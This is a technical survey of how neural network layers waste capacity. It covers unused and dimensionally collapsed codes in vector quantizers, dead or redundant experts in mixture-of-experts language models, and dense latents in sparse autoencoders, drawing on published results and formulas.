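With three dimensions and three levels in each, the output (1.2, −0.1, −2) becomes (1, 0, −1), one of 27 possible codes. Six dimensions with 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 64,000 codes. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding step, and the encoder learns to spread its outputs over the grid because that lowers reconstruction error.

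FSQ used nearly all its codes in most models without an extra loss to encourage use. In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, it used 100% of them, while a learned codebook used 81% even with such a loss. The generated images were about equally good. With larger codebooks, FSQ kept improving while the learned codebook got worse. This fits the drift view, but FSQ's grid also covers the entire range the outputs can reach, which removes the problem of a poor starting position.

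Lookup-free quantization (LFQ), which *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023) introduced for video and image generation, reduces the grid to two levels per dimension. Each code is a list of signs, so 16 dimensions give 65,536 codes. These codes are fixed, so they can't fall behind the encoder's outputs, but the encoder may still use only a few of them. LFQ includes an entropy loss, which *WeTok* (2025) describes as a measure against poor codebook utilization.

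*VP-VAE*, by Zhai and colleagues, trains without a codebook. It adds random shifts to the encoder's outputs, about as large as the errors that a codebook of the intended size would cause, and builds the codes by K-means only after training. Codes therefore can't fall behind the encoder's outputs or miss updates during training, yet their use was still very uneven on speech. With 16,384 codes, the perplexity of code use was about 750, compared with about 240 for FSQ. On photographs, both reached about 13,000. *VP-VAE*'s speech reconstructions were nevertheless far better than SimVQ's. Such uneven use probably reflects the data, since a recording contains many similar moments of silence.

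Hash routing is the closest counterpart for experts. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) assigned every token in the vocabulary to an expert before training and never changed the assignment. They argue that a learned router keeps changing which tokens an expert receives while the expert is still learning to process them. On text from online discussions, they compared hash routing with the Switch Transformer, which uses a learned router and a load-balancing loss. The values are perplexities, where lower is better.

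| Arrangement of experts | Learned router | Hash routing |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| One layer of 128 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Five layers of 16 | 23.00 | 23.21 |

The fixed assignment did better with many experts in one layer and slightly worse with few experts in each of several layers. Stability alone was not enough, because the model did worse than one without experts (25.07 against 24.90) when Roller and colleagues assigned experts by a token's position in the text. Position is equally stable but only weakly related to the token's content. With hash routing, the token vectors that reach an expert still drift as earlier layers learn, but the expert keeps receiving them and can adapt.

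### The ImageNet comparison

*NSVQ* compares these methods on ImageNet with about 65,000 codes. The baseline, VQGAN, is a VQ-VAE with adversarial training. VQGAN-FC gives the code vectors fewer dimensions and scales them to equal length.

| Method | Codes that move at each step | Utilization | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Selected codes | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| VQGAN with moving averages | Selected codes | 4.5% | 3.23 |
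| VQGAN-FC, 8 dimensions | Selected codes | 100% | 2.63 |
| LFQ | None | 100% | 2.88 |
| FSQ | None | 100% | 2.80 |
| SimVQ | All codes | 100% | 2.39 |
| NSVQ | All codes, mainly nearby ones | 100% | 2.10 |

Methods that move either all codes or none use the whole codebook, and the two that move all codes also reconstruct images best. NSVQ's lead over SimVQ is less certain than it looks in the table, because Zhu and colleagues report an rFID of 2.24 for SimVQ in their own paper, which equals NSVQ's result before freezing. The table's values for VQGAN, FSQ and LFQ exactly match those in Zhu and colleagues' table, so Lu and colleagues probably took them from that paper. Those models were trained for 50 epochs, while NSVQ was trained for 70.

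VQGAN-FC is a problem for the drift view. Its encoder drifts like any other and only selected codes move, yet it used every code when the vectors had 8 dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the same method used 1.4%. Shorter vectors may leave less room for codes to end up far from the inputs, but in that case the shape of the space matters as much as the movement. Moving averages raise a similar difficulty. In the smaller experiments of *Beyond Stationarity*, on face photographs, they kept all codes in use at every codebook size, although unselected codes did not move. Drift seems to leave codes unused only under some conditions, most clearly when the codebook is large and the vectors are long.

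### Layers whose inputs stand still

Experts' inputs change during training, but there is little evidence that experts die because they fall behind. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, most suppressed experts recovered even though the rest of the language model had kept learning in the meantime. Those experts evidently survived that much drift, but token vectors may change much faster early in training, when an idle expert has also learned less.

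The view cannot explain why latents die in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because an SAE's inputs do not drift. A bad starting position explains many of these deaths, but not the ones that Simon and colleagues saw during training in their mean-centered SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Since the inputs were fixed, only the SAE's own weights and biases could have changed.

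## The view that full use can hide lost capacity

A layer can use all its units and still waste most of its capacity. In the ImageNet comparison above, five methods used all of their roughly 65,000 codes, yet their rFID ranged from 2.10 to 2.88. Lu and colleagues, whose method scored best, conclude that utilization alone doesn't capture a codebook's quality. If so, reviving every dead unit may leave a larger loss in place. Capacity can also be lost when codes crowd into a few dimensions, when experts process their share of tokens without affecting the output, or when latents activate without adding anything new.

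### Codes that fill only four dimensions

WavTokenizer, an audio model that turns speech into a sequence of codes, had full utilization but an effective dimension of 4. Zhao and colleagues trained it with 4,096 codes and 512-dimensional vectors, so it used less than 1% of the available dimensions. They call this *dimensional collapse*. Zhang, Shen and colleagues had already found in *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* (2025) that vector-quantized models typically settle at 4 to 10 dimensions. The decoder receives only the codes, so it can't recover any detail that the encoder would have expressed in the unused dimensions.

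Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model. It builds on a known result about linear autoencoders without a codebook, which learn the directions of the data one after another, in order of variance. If direction $j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$ and the network at first reproduces a small share $s$ of it, the share at time $t$ is

$$r_j(t) = \Big(1 + \frac{1-s}{s}\, e^{-4\sigma_j^2 t}\Big)^{-1}$$

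A direction with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as long to learn, but given enough time the network learns them all.

A codebook changes this because $K$ codes can convey at most $\log_2 K$ bits about each vector. The model replaces the codebook with the best possible way of spending those bits, which information theory gives exactly for normally distributed data. Let $v_j$ be the variance of the encoder's output along direction $j$. Only directions whose variance exceeds a threshold $D$, the *water level*, get any bits:

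$$\sum_{j:\,v_j > D} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{v_j}{D} = \log_2 K$$

The other directions reach the decoder as zeros.

As an example that is not from the paper, suppose a codebook has 1,024 codes, or 10 bits, and the encoder has learned three directions with a variance of 1 each when quantization begins. The water level is then $2^{-20/3}$, or about 0.01. A fourth direction whose variance has reached only 0.005 is below that level, so it gets no bits. If quantization had begun later, when that direction had a variance of 0.5, the level would have been 0.026 and the direction would have stayed in use.

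A direction below the water level also stops learning. Let the encoder scale it by $u_j$ and the decoder by $w_j$. The decoder receives zero along this direction, so $w_j$ gets no gradient. The encoder's scale follows

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = 2\sigma_j^2\,(w_j - \beta u_j)$$

The $w_j$ term comes from the straight-through estimator and enlarges the encoder's output. The $\beta u_j$ term comes from the commitment loss and pulls the output back toward the zero that the quantizer returned. With $\beta = 1$ and equal scales, the two terms cancel and the direction freezes. Meanwhile, the directions above the water level keep growing and raise it, so frozen directions never rise back above it and others may freeze too. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.25$, $u_j$ could grow to four times $w_j$ before it stopped, so a direction just below the level might rise above it, though this is an inference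 from the formula.

Once training settles with $m$ directions in use, the reconstruction error is

$$m D + \sum_{\text{frozen } j} \sigma_j^2$$

If the same directions stay frozen, adding codes lowers $D$ but doesn't change the sum, so the error can't fall below a fixed level. In a simulation with 64 directions, codebooks of 10, 14 and 18 bits ended with effective dimensions of 3, 4 and 5. Going from three dimensions to five took 256 times as many codes.

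In the model, the quantizer is always the best possible one for the encoder's current outputs. This excludes starved codes, poor starting positions and lagging codes, but the dimensions still collapse.

### Training without the codebook first

In this model the collapse depends on when quantization starts, so Zhao and colleagues delay quantization. Their *autoencoder warm-up* pretrains the model without a codebook, as Zhao, Zou and colleagues did in 2024. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same step, which it calls "deferred quantization", but does not link it to lost dimensions.

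Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues tested warm-up on VQGAN with 20,000 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Every run lasted 100,000 steps, including any warm-up. In the table, "resets" means that K-means set the initial codes and encoder outputs replaced dead codes during training. The warm-up runs had no codebook for the first 40,000 steps and then used resets too.

| Codes | Training | Utilization | Effective dimension | rFID |
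|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Plain | 82.7% | 2 | 87.8 |
| 16,384 | Plain | 8.0% | 2 | 81.0 |
| 65,536 | Plain | 2.2% | 2 | 83.6 |
| 1,024 | Resets | 100% | 3 | 74.2 |
| 16,384 | Resets | 99.9% | 3 | 69.7 |
| 65,536 | Resets | 47.0% | 5 | 67.9 |
| 1,024 | Warm-up and resets | 100% | 19 | 61.3 |
| 16,384 | Warm-up and resets | 99.8% | 17 | 50.6 |
| 65,536 | Warm-up and resets | 97.0% | 18 | 43.9 |

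Under plain training, using 64 times as many codes left the average pixel error unchanged at 0.153. The runs with 16,384 codes are the best test of the view, because resets alone brought nearly every code into use. Warm-up left utilization about the same but raised the effective dimension from 3 to 17 and cut rFID by more than a quarter. On the full ImageNet, with the same number of codes, a 20,000-step warm-up raised the effective dimension from 5 to 16 and cut rFID from 7.07 to 5.35.

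Higher dimension doesn't explain the whole gain. In the smaller experiment with 16,384 codes, a 1,000-step warm-up raised the dimension only from 3 to 4 but cut rFID from 69.7 to 61.9. At 5,000 steps the dimension was 7 and rFID was 51.4. Longer warm-ups added ten more dimensions but hardly lowered rFID. Warm-up also trains the encoder before K-means runs, so part of the early gain may come from better starting positions.

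The audio example is weaker evidence than it first appears. With 4,096 codes, warm-up raised the dimension from 4 to 11, but PESQ, a measure of speech quality, fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.28. Zhao and colleagues conclude that four dimensions were enough for that many codes. Larger codebooks benefited from warm-up, but simply counting the used codes would also have revealed their problem, since utilization without warm-up was only 16.9% for 8,192 codes and 8.4% for 16,384. Warm-up raised both to 100%, and with 65,536 codes PESQ reached 2.63.

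One can choose the length of the warm-up by applying the water-level formula to the variances of the unquantized encoder's outputs. The formula gives an upper limit on the final dimension, which held in all 24 image settings that Zhao and colleagues checked. Their practical rule is to stop the warm-up once the effective dimension levels off.

### Spreading the codes, or reducing the error

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also trace lost dimensions to suppressed low-variance directions, in *Unveiling And Addressing Dimensional Collapse In Vector Quantization Models Via Codebook Regularization*. They add a term to the loss that restores those directions in the codebook, instead of delaying quantization. They report better reconstructions and better generated images. Two of their released models apply the term to SimVQ, which already uses every code in most image experiments.

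Zhang, Shen and colleagues, however, found that forcing a model to use more dimensions, for instance by regularizing the rank, could make its results worse. Their own method splits each vector into several low-dimensional parts and quantizes each part separately. Their finding may be compatible with the one on warm-up, since extra dimensions help only if the encoder has learned something to put in them, and warm-up gives it time to do so before the codebook limits it. This is an inference, and no experiment here compares all three methods.

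Squared quantization error is another candidate to replace utilization as the goal. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 quantizers, each with 65,536 possible codes, on the outputs of one frozen encoder. The rank correlation with rFID was 0.996 for quantization error and −0.540 for utilization. A codebook updated with moving averages used only 65.5% of its codes, but it had a lower quantization error and a better rFID (0.99 against 1.23) than FSQ, which used all of its codes.

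This comparison can't detect dimensional collapse, because a frozen encoder can't lose dimensions. Quantization error may not reveal this collapse in ordinary training either. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a frozen direction adds only its small encoder variance $v_j$ to the quantization error, but adds its full data variance $\sigma_j^2$ to the reconstruction error. An encoder that discards detail therefore makes its outputs easier to quantize.

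### Experts that receive tokens but have no effect

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a hidden loss of capacity in language models with 768 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. Their main model had about 60 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active per token. Each layer also had a shared expert, and an adjustable bias on the experts' scores balanced the load. Training and validation loss fell normally, and the load-balancing measures showed no distinctive sign of a problem. In the lower layers, however, the norm of the routed experts' weights grew at first and then shrank to less than a tenth of its initial value. The effect was worst in the first MoE layer, while the shared expert's norm remained normal.

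To test whether these experts still mattered, Jin and colleagues masked every routed expert in an affected layer. The model's quality barely changed, so the experts contributed little even though tokens still reached them. Load statistics can't reveal this because they only record where tokens go.

The shrinkage comes from AdamW, the optimizer, which updates each weight $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon} + \omega\,\theta\right)$$

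Here $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{v}$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and $\omega$ is the weight decay, 0.1 in these runs. The small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. When gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, their size cancels out and the weight takes a step of normal size. But when a weight's gradients are around $10^{-10}$, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator and the step is only about 1% of normal. Jin and colleagues found lower-layer experts with gradients this small.

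Weight decay does not weaken along with the gradient. At an illustrative average learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, decay alone would shrink a weight to about 7% ($e^{-2.7}$) of its initial size over the 90,000 steps of training. This shrinking probably weakens the gradient further. An expert combines three matrices by multiplication, so if all three shrink to a tenth of their size, the output falls to roughly a thousandth and each matrix's gradient to roughly a hundredth. This feedback is an inference from the expert's formula, but it would explain why masking does so little harm.

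Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ or switching to Muon kept the norms healthy. The effect of Muon's $\epsilon$ depends on its size relative to the norm of a whole matrix, which is far larger than a typical entry. Jin and colleagues estimate that its usual value of $10^{-7}$ acts like an AdamW $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-11}$ for matrices of this shape. Yet downstream performance did not improve to match with either change. A smaller $\epsilon$ enlarges the steps, but once the later layers have learned to do without an expert's output, the gradient carries little information about how to make that output useful.

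According to Jin and colleagues, the first few thousand training steps determine whether the collapse occurs. To prevent it, they temporarily add a second loss that trains the first MoE layer to predict the next token directly from its own output. Later layers can't reduce this loss, so the first layer has to learn useful features, and later layers come to rely on them before the extra loss is removed. In a model with 180 billion parameters, applying the loss for 4,000 of 135,000 steps prevented the collapse and improved validation loss and load balance. Scores rose by 2.8 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 4.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro.

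These gains suggest that the idle capacity was worth having, and that the lower layers did not simply need fewer experts. They don't prove this, because an early prediction loss might also help a model without collapsed layers. Jin and colleagues also chose an unusually sparse, narrow and deep design to make the failure easier to see, but they found collapsed layers in released models too, including MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max.

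In the starvation view, experts in the same layer compete with each other. Here the layers above take over the role of a whole layer of experts, and balancing the load within that layer can't prevent this.

### Balanced but interchangeable experts

Experts can also waste capacity by being redundant, even when all of them are used. In experiments from July 2026 on models with 512 experts per layer, Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish *over-specialization*, in which a few experts take most of the tokens and the rest get too few, from *under-specialization*, in which several experts respond to similar tokens and each adds little that the others don't. An under-specialized layer may still have a perfectly even load.

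Comparing the experts' weights may not expose this redundancy, because random initialization makes the weights differ even if the experts never learn different roles. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (2026) defines a more direct measure, the average squared cosine similarity between the outputs of experts selected for the same token. Li, Jin and colleagues instead measure the gap between the router's highest score for each token and its eighth-highest, which belongs to the last expert selected. A small gap means that the router scores the selected experts about equally, and that they are almost interchangeable with the next candidates.

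With AdamW, early layers were more prone to under-specialization and later layers to over-specialization. Li, Jin and colleagues suggest that token vectors in early layers are not yet diverse enough to guide the router. In any case, an even load is weak evidence that experts have learned roles. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* that a router with random weights already spreads tokens across experts if the token vectors are diverse.

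Token counts also don't measure how much weight each expert's output gets. Li, Jin and colleagues therefore also compute a mass-based MaxVio, which replaces each expert's token count with the total weight $\sum_x g_i(x)$ that its outputs receive.

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two per token. Half of the tokens go to A and C, and the other half go to B and D. A and B always get a weight of 0.9, while C and D get 0.1. Every expert processes half of the tokens, so the ordinary MaxVio is zero. But A and B each receive 45% of the total weight, against a fair share of 25%, so the mass-based MaxVio is 0.8.

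The same experiments show how a loss term can do harm when builders mistake its purpose. The router *z-loss* keeps scores from growing so large that they cause numerical errors. For one token it is

$$L_z = \Big(\ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}\Big)^2$$

The z-loss doesn't reward balance, although many builders also treat it as a balancing tool. With 512 experts, the formula gives a loss of zero if every score is −ln 512, or about −6.24, which weights all experts equally. It also gives a loss of practically zero if one expert always scores 0 and the others score −30, which gives that one expert nearly all the weight. Li, Jin and colleagues found that a large coefficient on the z-loss caused severe collapse in the last layer, where a few experts already tend to dominate. The same loss happened to reduce under-specialization in the first layers.

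### Live latents that add little

Evidence of this problem in SAEs goes back to *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023). Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model and found no truly dead latents, but about 60% activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare latents, 97.5% had almost the same encoder row, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. On one input, 95% of them activated together. They contributed little to the SAE, which preserved 92% of the language model's performance with them and 91% without them.

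By the end of training, most of these latents activated about once every 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. At that rate, a latent would activate at least 300 times in a window of 10 million tokens, so it would count as alive under the usual test.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the L1 penalty was slowly causing these latents to die. A latent stays inactive most reliably when its encoder row puts almost all the data on its negative side, so useless latents would converge on the same row. A latent gets fewer updates as it fires less often, so it could take very long to die. This would explain why the shared direction reappeared with a different random seed, and why a new one formed when Nanda ruled out the first. But the commenter also expected the latents to fire less and less often, whereas Nanda saw them fire more often late in training. That trend is harder to interpret because Nanda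 periodically reset the latents that fired least often.

Later work usually measures redundancy by the similarity of decoder columns. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defends this choice with an argument about latents that share an encoder row. If latents $i$ and $j$ always activate together with the same strength, one latent with the decoder column $d_i + d_j$ can replace both and lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training should therefore remove such pairs, although latents that rarely activate get few updates that could remove them. Nanda's rare latents had very different decoder columns, so comparing decoder columns would not have flagged them.

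Near-duplicate decoder columns seem uncommon in at least some large SAEs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compares each latent with its nearest neighbour in SAEs for a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbours were much more similar than random directions, but only some of the SAEs had a small group of latents (10 to 100) with a similarity above 0.97. For the image classifier Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours.

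The design of the SAE also affects how many latents are near-duplicates. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) examines SAEs that divide their latents among several experts and use a router to choose between them. Many latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.9 when the router picked one expert per input, and far fewer did when it picked two or more. A likely reason is that when only one expert is active, each expert needs its own copy of any concept that appears across their inputs. Another design change, *feature scaling*, cut the share of these near-duplicates by more than half when about 16 latents were active.

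Latents can overlap without being near-duplicates. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes evidence that many latents are sparse mixtures of a smaller set of "meta-latents". It also describes how a latent for punctuation can split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. *C²R* (2026) treats such overlap as waste and penalizes each latent by the squared similarity between its decoder column and the most similar other column, so nearly perpendicular latents receive almost no penalty.

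But a separate comma latent may be what a researcher wants. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that whether two latents count as the same feature depends on whether one compares their decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output or written explanations. Wasted capacity is therefore harder to determine for live latents than for experts, which researchers can test directly by masking.

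### Why utilization is still worth checking

Low use is still a sign of a problem, even if full use proves little. Fang, Mou and colleagues prove that a codebook with the lowest possible quantization error uses every code, unless fewer codes could already reproduce the data exactly. If a code is idle, some other code must represent inputs that differ. Splitting those inputs into two groups with different averages and giving the idle code to one group reduces the error. The reverse doesn't hold, because all the codes can be in use but badly placed.

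The theorem concerns only the best possible codebook, but real codebooks also do badly when very few codes are in use. In the comparison of 13 quantizers, the one with 0.2% utilization had an rFID of 5.05, and the others all scored 1.38 or better. Using more of the codes often helps, as it did when Reyhanian and Wiskott reset inactive codes and shortened the code vectors.

Effective dimension can also mislead if utilization isn't checked. Zhao and colleagues trained VQGAN without the commitment loss, which, according to their theory, freezes weak directions. The codebook's effective dimension was 248 to 254 out of a possible 256, but utilization was 3.7% with 1,024 codes and practically zero with 65,536, and rFID was 161 or worse. The effective dimension was high because it included the unselected codes, which had stayed at their random starting positions, spread through the whole space.

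## Units that are selected almost every time

The layer selects some units for nearly every input, so whether one of them is on or off does little to distinguish inputs. In a TopK SAE, such a unit also takes one of the $k$ places on nearly every token. With $k = 64$, ten of these latents leave 54 places for all the others. Whether this wastes capacity depends on what the units represent. Researchers disagree about that for dense latents, which are usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens.

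### The case that dense latents are a training fault

The constant offset that kills some latents at the start of training also makes others fire all the time. A random encoder row is as likely to point along the mean activation as away from it, so in a ReLU SAE the formula $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$ gives the share of latents that start always on as well as the share that start dead. At a $\gamma$ of 15, about 39% are always on and 39% never on, which leaves 22% that respond to the input. (The extension to always-on latents is an inference from the symmetry.)

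These always-on latents then come to represent the mean, which the shared bias learns much more slowly. Their decoder columns have length 1, so their activations must be proportional to the length of the mean. In the SAEs that Simon and colleagues trained on AlphaFold3, ESM3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the bias had captured less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

The usual sparsity penalty does little to discourage dense latents. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a penalty on the number of active latents controls only their average frequency. If latent $i$ is active on a share $f_i$ of tokens, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_i f_i$. One latent active on half of all tokens then costs as much as 500 latents that are each active on one token in 1,000. Their alternative adds a quadratic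 term, which one can write as

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\Big(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\Big)$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term begins to dominate. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the single dense latent costs about six times as much as the 500 rare ones.

Smith and colleagues tested this on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a chat version of the language model Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most high-frequency latents and barely changed the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same average number of active latents, but still compared well with TopK.

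The effect on interpretability is harder to judge. Smith and colleagues had a language model explain each latent and then predict its activations from the explanation. The new penalty showed no clear benefit when scores were averaged equally over latents, but it tended to score higher than the standard penalty when each latent was weighted by how often it activates. The researchers prefer the weighted average because thousands of trivial latents could give an SAE a high unweighted score while a few uninterpretable dense latents did most of the reconstruction.

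They also doubt that removing dense latents is the right goal. The penalty may only split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. If the dense latents describe a signal present on every token, splitting them would improve the score but make the SAE a less accurate description of what the model represents.

### Evidence that dense latents carry real signals

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then set the activations' component in the subspace spanned by its dense latents to zero. A new SAE trained on the modified activations formed very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents, dense latents formed again. Both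 results held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

This shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it could still be a constant offset. Removing the dense subspace also removes whatever part of the mean lies in it, so we would expect the same outcome if dense latents were a training fault. The control run probably also differs in how much variance it removes, although it removes the same number of latents.

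The geometry of the latents is better evidence against a pure offset. Most dense latents come in *antipodal pairs*, whose encoder rows and decoder columns both point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score each latent by

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

which approaches 1 when both cosines approach −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. (Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues did not find any such pairs.) The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

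A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs a pair of latents, one for each sign, to represent a signal that takes both positive and negative values. A constant offset would need only one latent. The pairs therefore suggest signals that vary from token to token, but this is an inference and doesn't show that the model uses those signals.

Sun and colleagues looked for uses in a published set of SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified six classes.

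| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion | Steering changes the topic of the output |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing one pair lowers the output's entropy |
| Alphabet | Possible next tokens with the same first letter | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
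| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts when the latent is active |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The context-binding latents could explain why dense latents often look uninterpretable. Their role depends on the text, so an explanation based on many texts at once would miss it. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one side of a pair while it continued a text, and a second language model judged which side the continuation matched. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

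The nullspace latents have the clearest link to the model's computation. They lie along directions that hardly affect the scores of individual next tokens. Sun and colleagues found that removing one pair of these latents still changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and that the effect shrank when they froze the scale factor of the final normalization. The model apparently uses the size of the component along these directions to adjust its confidence.

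These classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may point in arbitrary directions within a meaningful subspace. If several latents are active together on almost every token, rotating their directions can leave both the reconstruction and the number of active latents nearly unchanged, so the training loss barely favors one set of directions over another. In an earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the dense subspace stayed the same across random seeds but the individual latents did not, which supports this explanation.

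Other results on whether these units are interpretable are mixed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers. Six had a plausible interpretation, often related to grammar or punctuation, such as commas and newlines. There were no antipodal pairs, but pairs seen in SAEs need not appear in transcoders, which represent computations rather than activations. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), a few latents were active on almost all samples, and frequency did not correlate with interpretability. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied a model of molecular structure, found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band.

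Both sides are probably right about different latents. Sun and colleagues themselves found a group of very frequent latents that align with the SAE's decoder bias, as expected if these latents help to reconstruct an offset. Models of molecules may have more of them, since AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15. Nobody has yet measured $\gamma$ and counted pairs in the same SAEs to separate the two kinds.

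### Experts that every domain uses

Mixture-of-experts models also seem to rely on a few experts for very different inputs. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced CommitteeAudit, a method for finding these experts. They grouped the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine domains and averaged the router's weights within each. An expert became a candidate if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains. They kept each candidate that no other beat on both average rank and consistency of rank, and called the resulting group a *standing committee*.

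| Model | Routed experts | Selected per token | Shared experts | Committee size by layer | Committee's share of router weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

In a case study of two of the models, words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles grammar and the framing of a problem, and the other experts supply domain knowledge.

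The method may exaggerate how general the committees are. By default it records the router's choices only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way, so the same experts could appear in every domain because the last token is nearly the same. In a second test, on web text in ten languages, DeepSeek-V2-Lite again formed small committees, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers reported for both datasets, only 8 of the 28 committee members on web text were also members on MMLU. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one, so a stable core probably exists, but it is smaller than either test alone suggests.

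The busiest experts matter to the output. Wang, Xu and colleagues masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and gave its weight to the remaining experts. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. In layer 10 the committee was a single expert. The share of questions without a usable answer rose from 3% to more than a third. There was no comparison that masked other experts of similar weight, so the result doesn't show that committee members matter for any reason other than the load they carry.

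Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a simpler explanation, that a committee just reflects information that all the token vectors share. They also found that unrelated prompts could activate nearly the same experts in deeper layers while the model read them, but expert use diverged once the model began to write, which an audit of short prompts would miss.

### Experts that are always on by design

Some builders give common content a fixed place in shared experts, which bypass the router. The layer's output becomes

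$$y = \sum_{s} S_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where the $S_s$ are the shared experts. DeepSeek's models use them to hold common knowledge, so that the routed experts are free to specialize. A shared expert can do more than a bias, which adds the same vector to every output, because its output still depends on the token. It could compute something that every token needs but that differs from one token to the next.

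DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, but it still has committees among its routed experts, and its committee share is the largest in the table. This suggests that the shared experts do not take over all the common content. It does not show that shared experts have no effect, because the models differ in too many other ways and two shared experts may be too few.

### What very frequent codes hold

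In codebooks, a common component is different from a common input. A component that all encoder outputs share, such as their mean, doesn't need its own code, because the layer outputs only one code per position and each code has to contain the whole vector, including the shared component. Once the codes have reached the data, subtracting the same vector from every output and every code leaves all distances unchanged, so the same codes are selected.

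A very frequent code should stand for an input that keeps recurring almost unchanged. Silence in speech recordings is a likely example, and Zhai and colleagues suspected it was behind SimVQ's collapse. Frequent use is then harmless, since giving silence more codes would hardly reduce the error. If a frequent code covers inputs that differ a lot, its neighbours have probably died or never reached the data. To tell the two cases apart, one can measure both how often the layer selects each code and how much of the total quantization error that code causes.

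### Does common content need a unit of its own?

One hypothesis that could connect these cases is that a layer without a bias or shared unit for content common to most inputs uses ordinary units to represent it. Each of the papers above studies one kind of layer, so applying the hypothesis to all three is an inference.

The mean-aligned latents reported by Simon and colleagues are the best support for the hypothesis. But those SAEs had a bias that could have held the mean, so giving a signal a place outside the latents is not enough to keep it out of them. The hypothesis needs another change to account for the antipodal pairs. Their signals vary, so no constant bias could hold them, and an SAE would need a few directions exempt from the sparsity limit. Sun and colleagues suggest designs of this kind.

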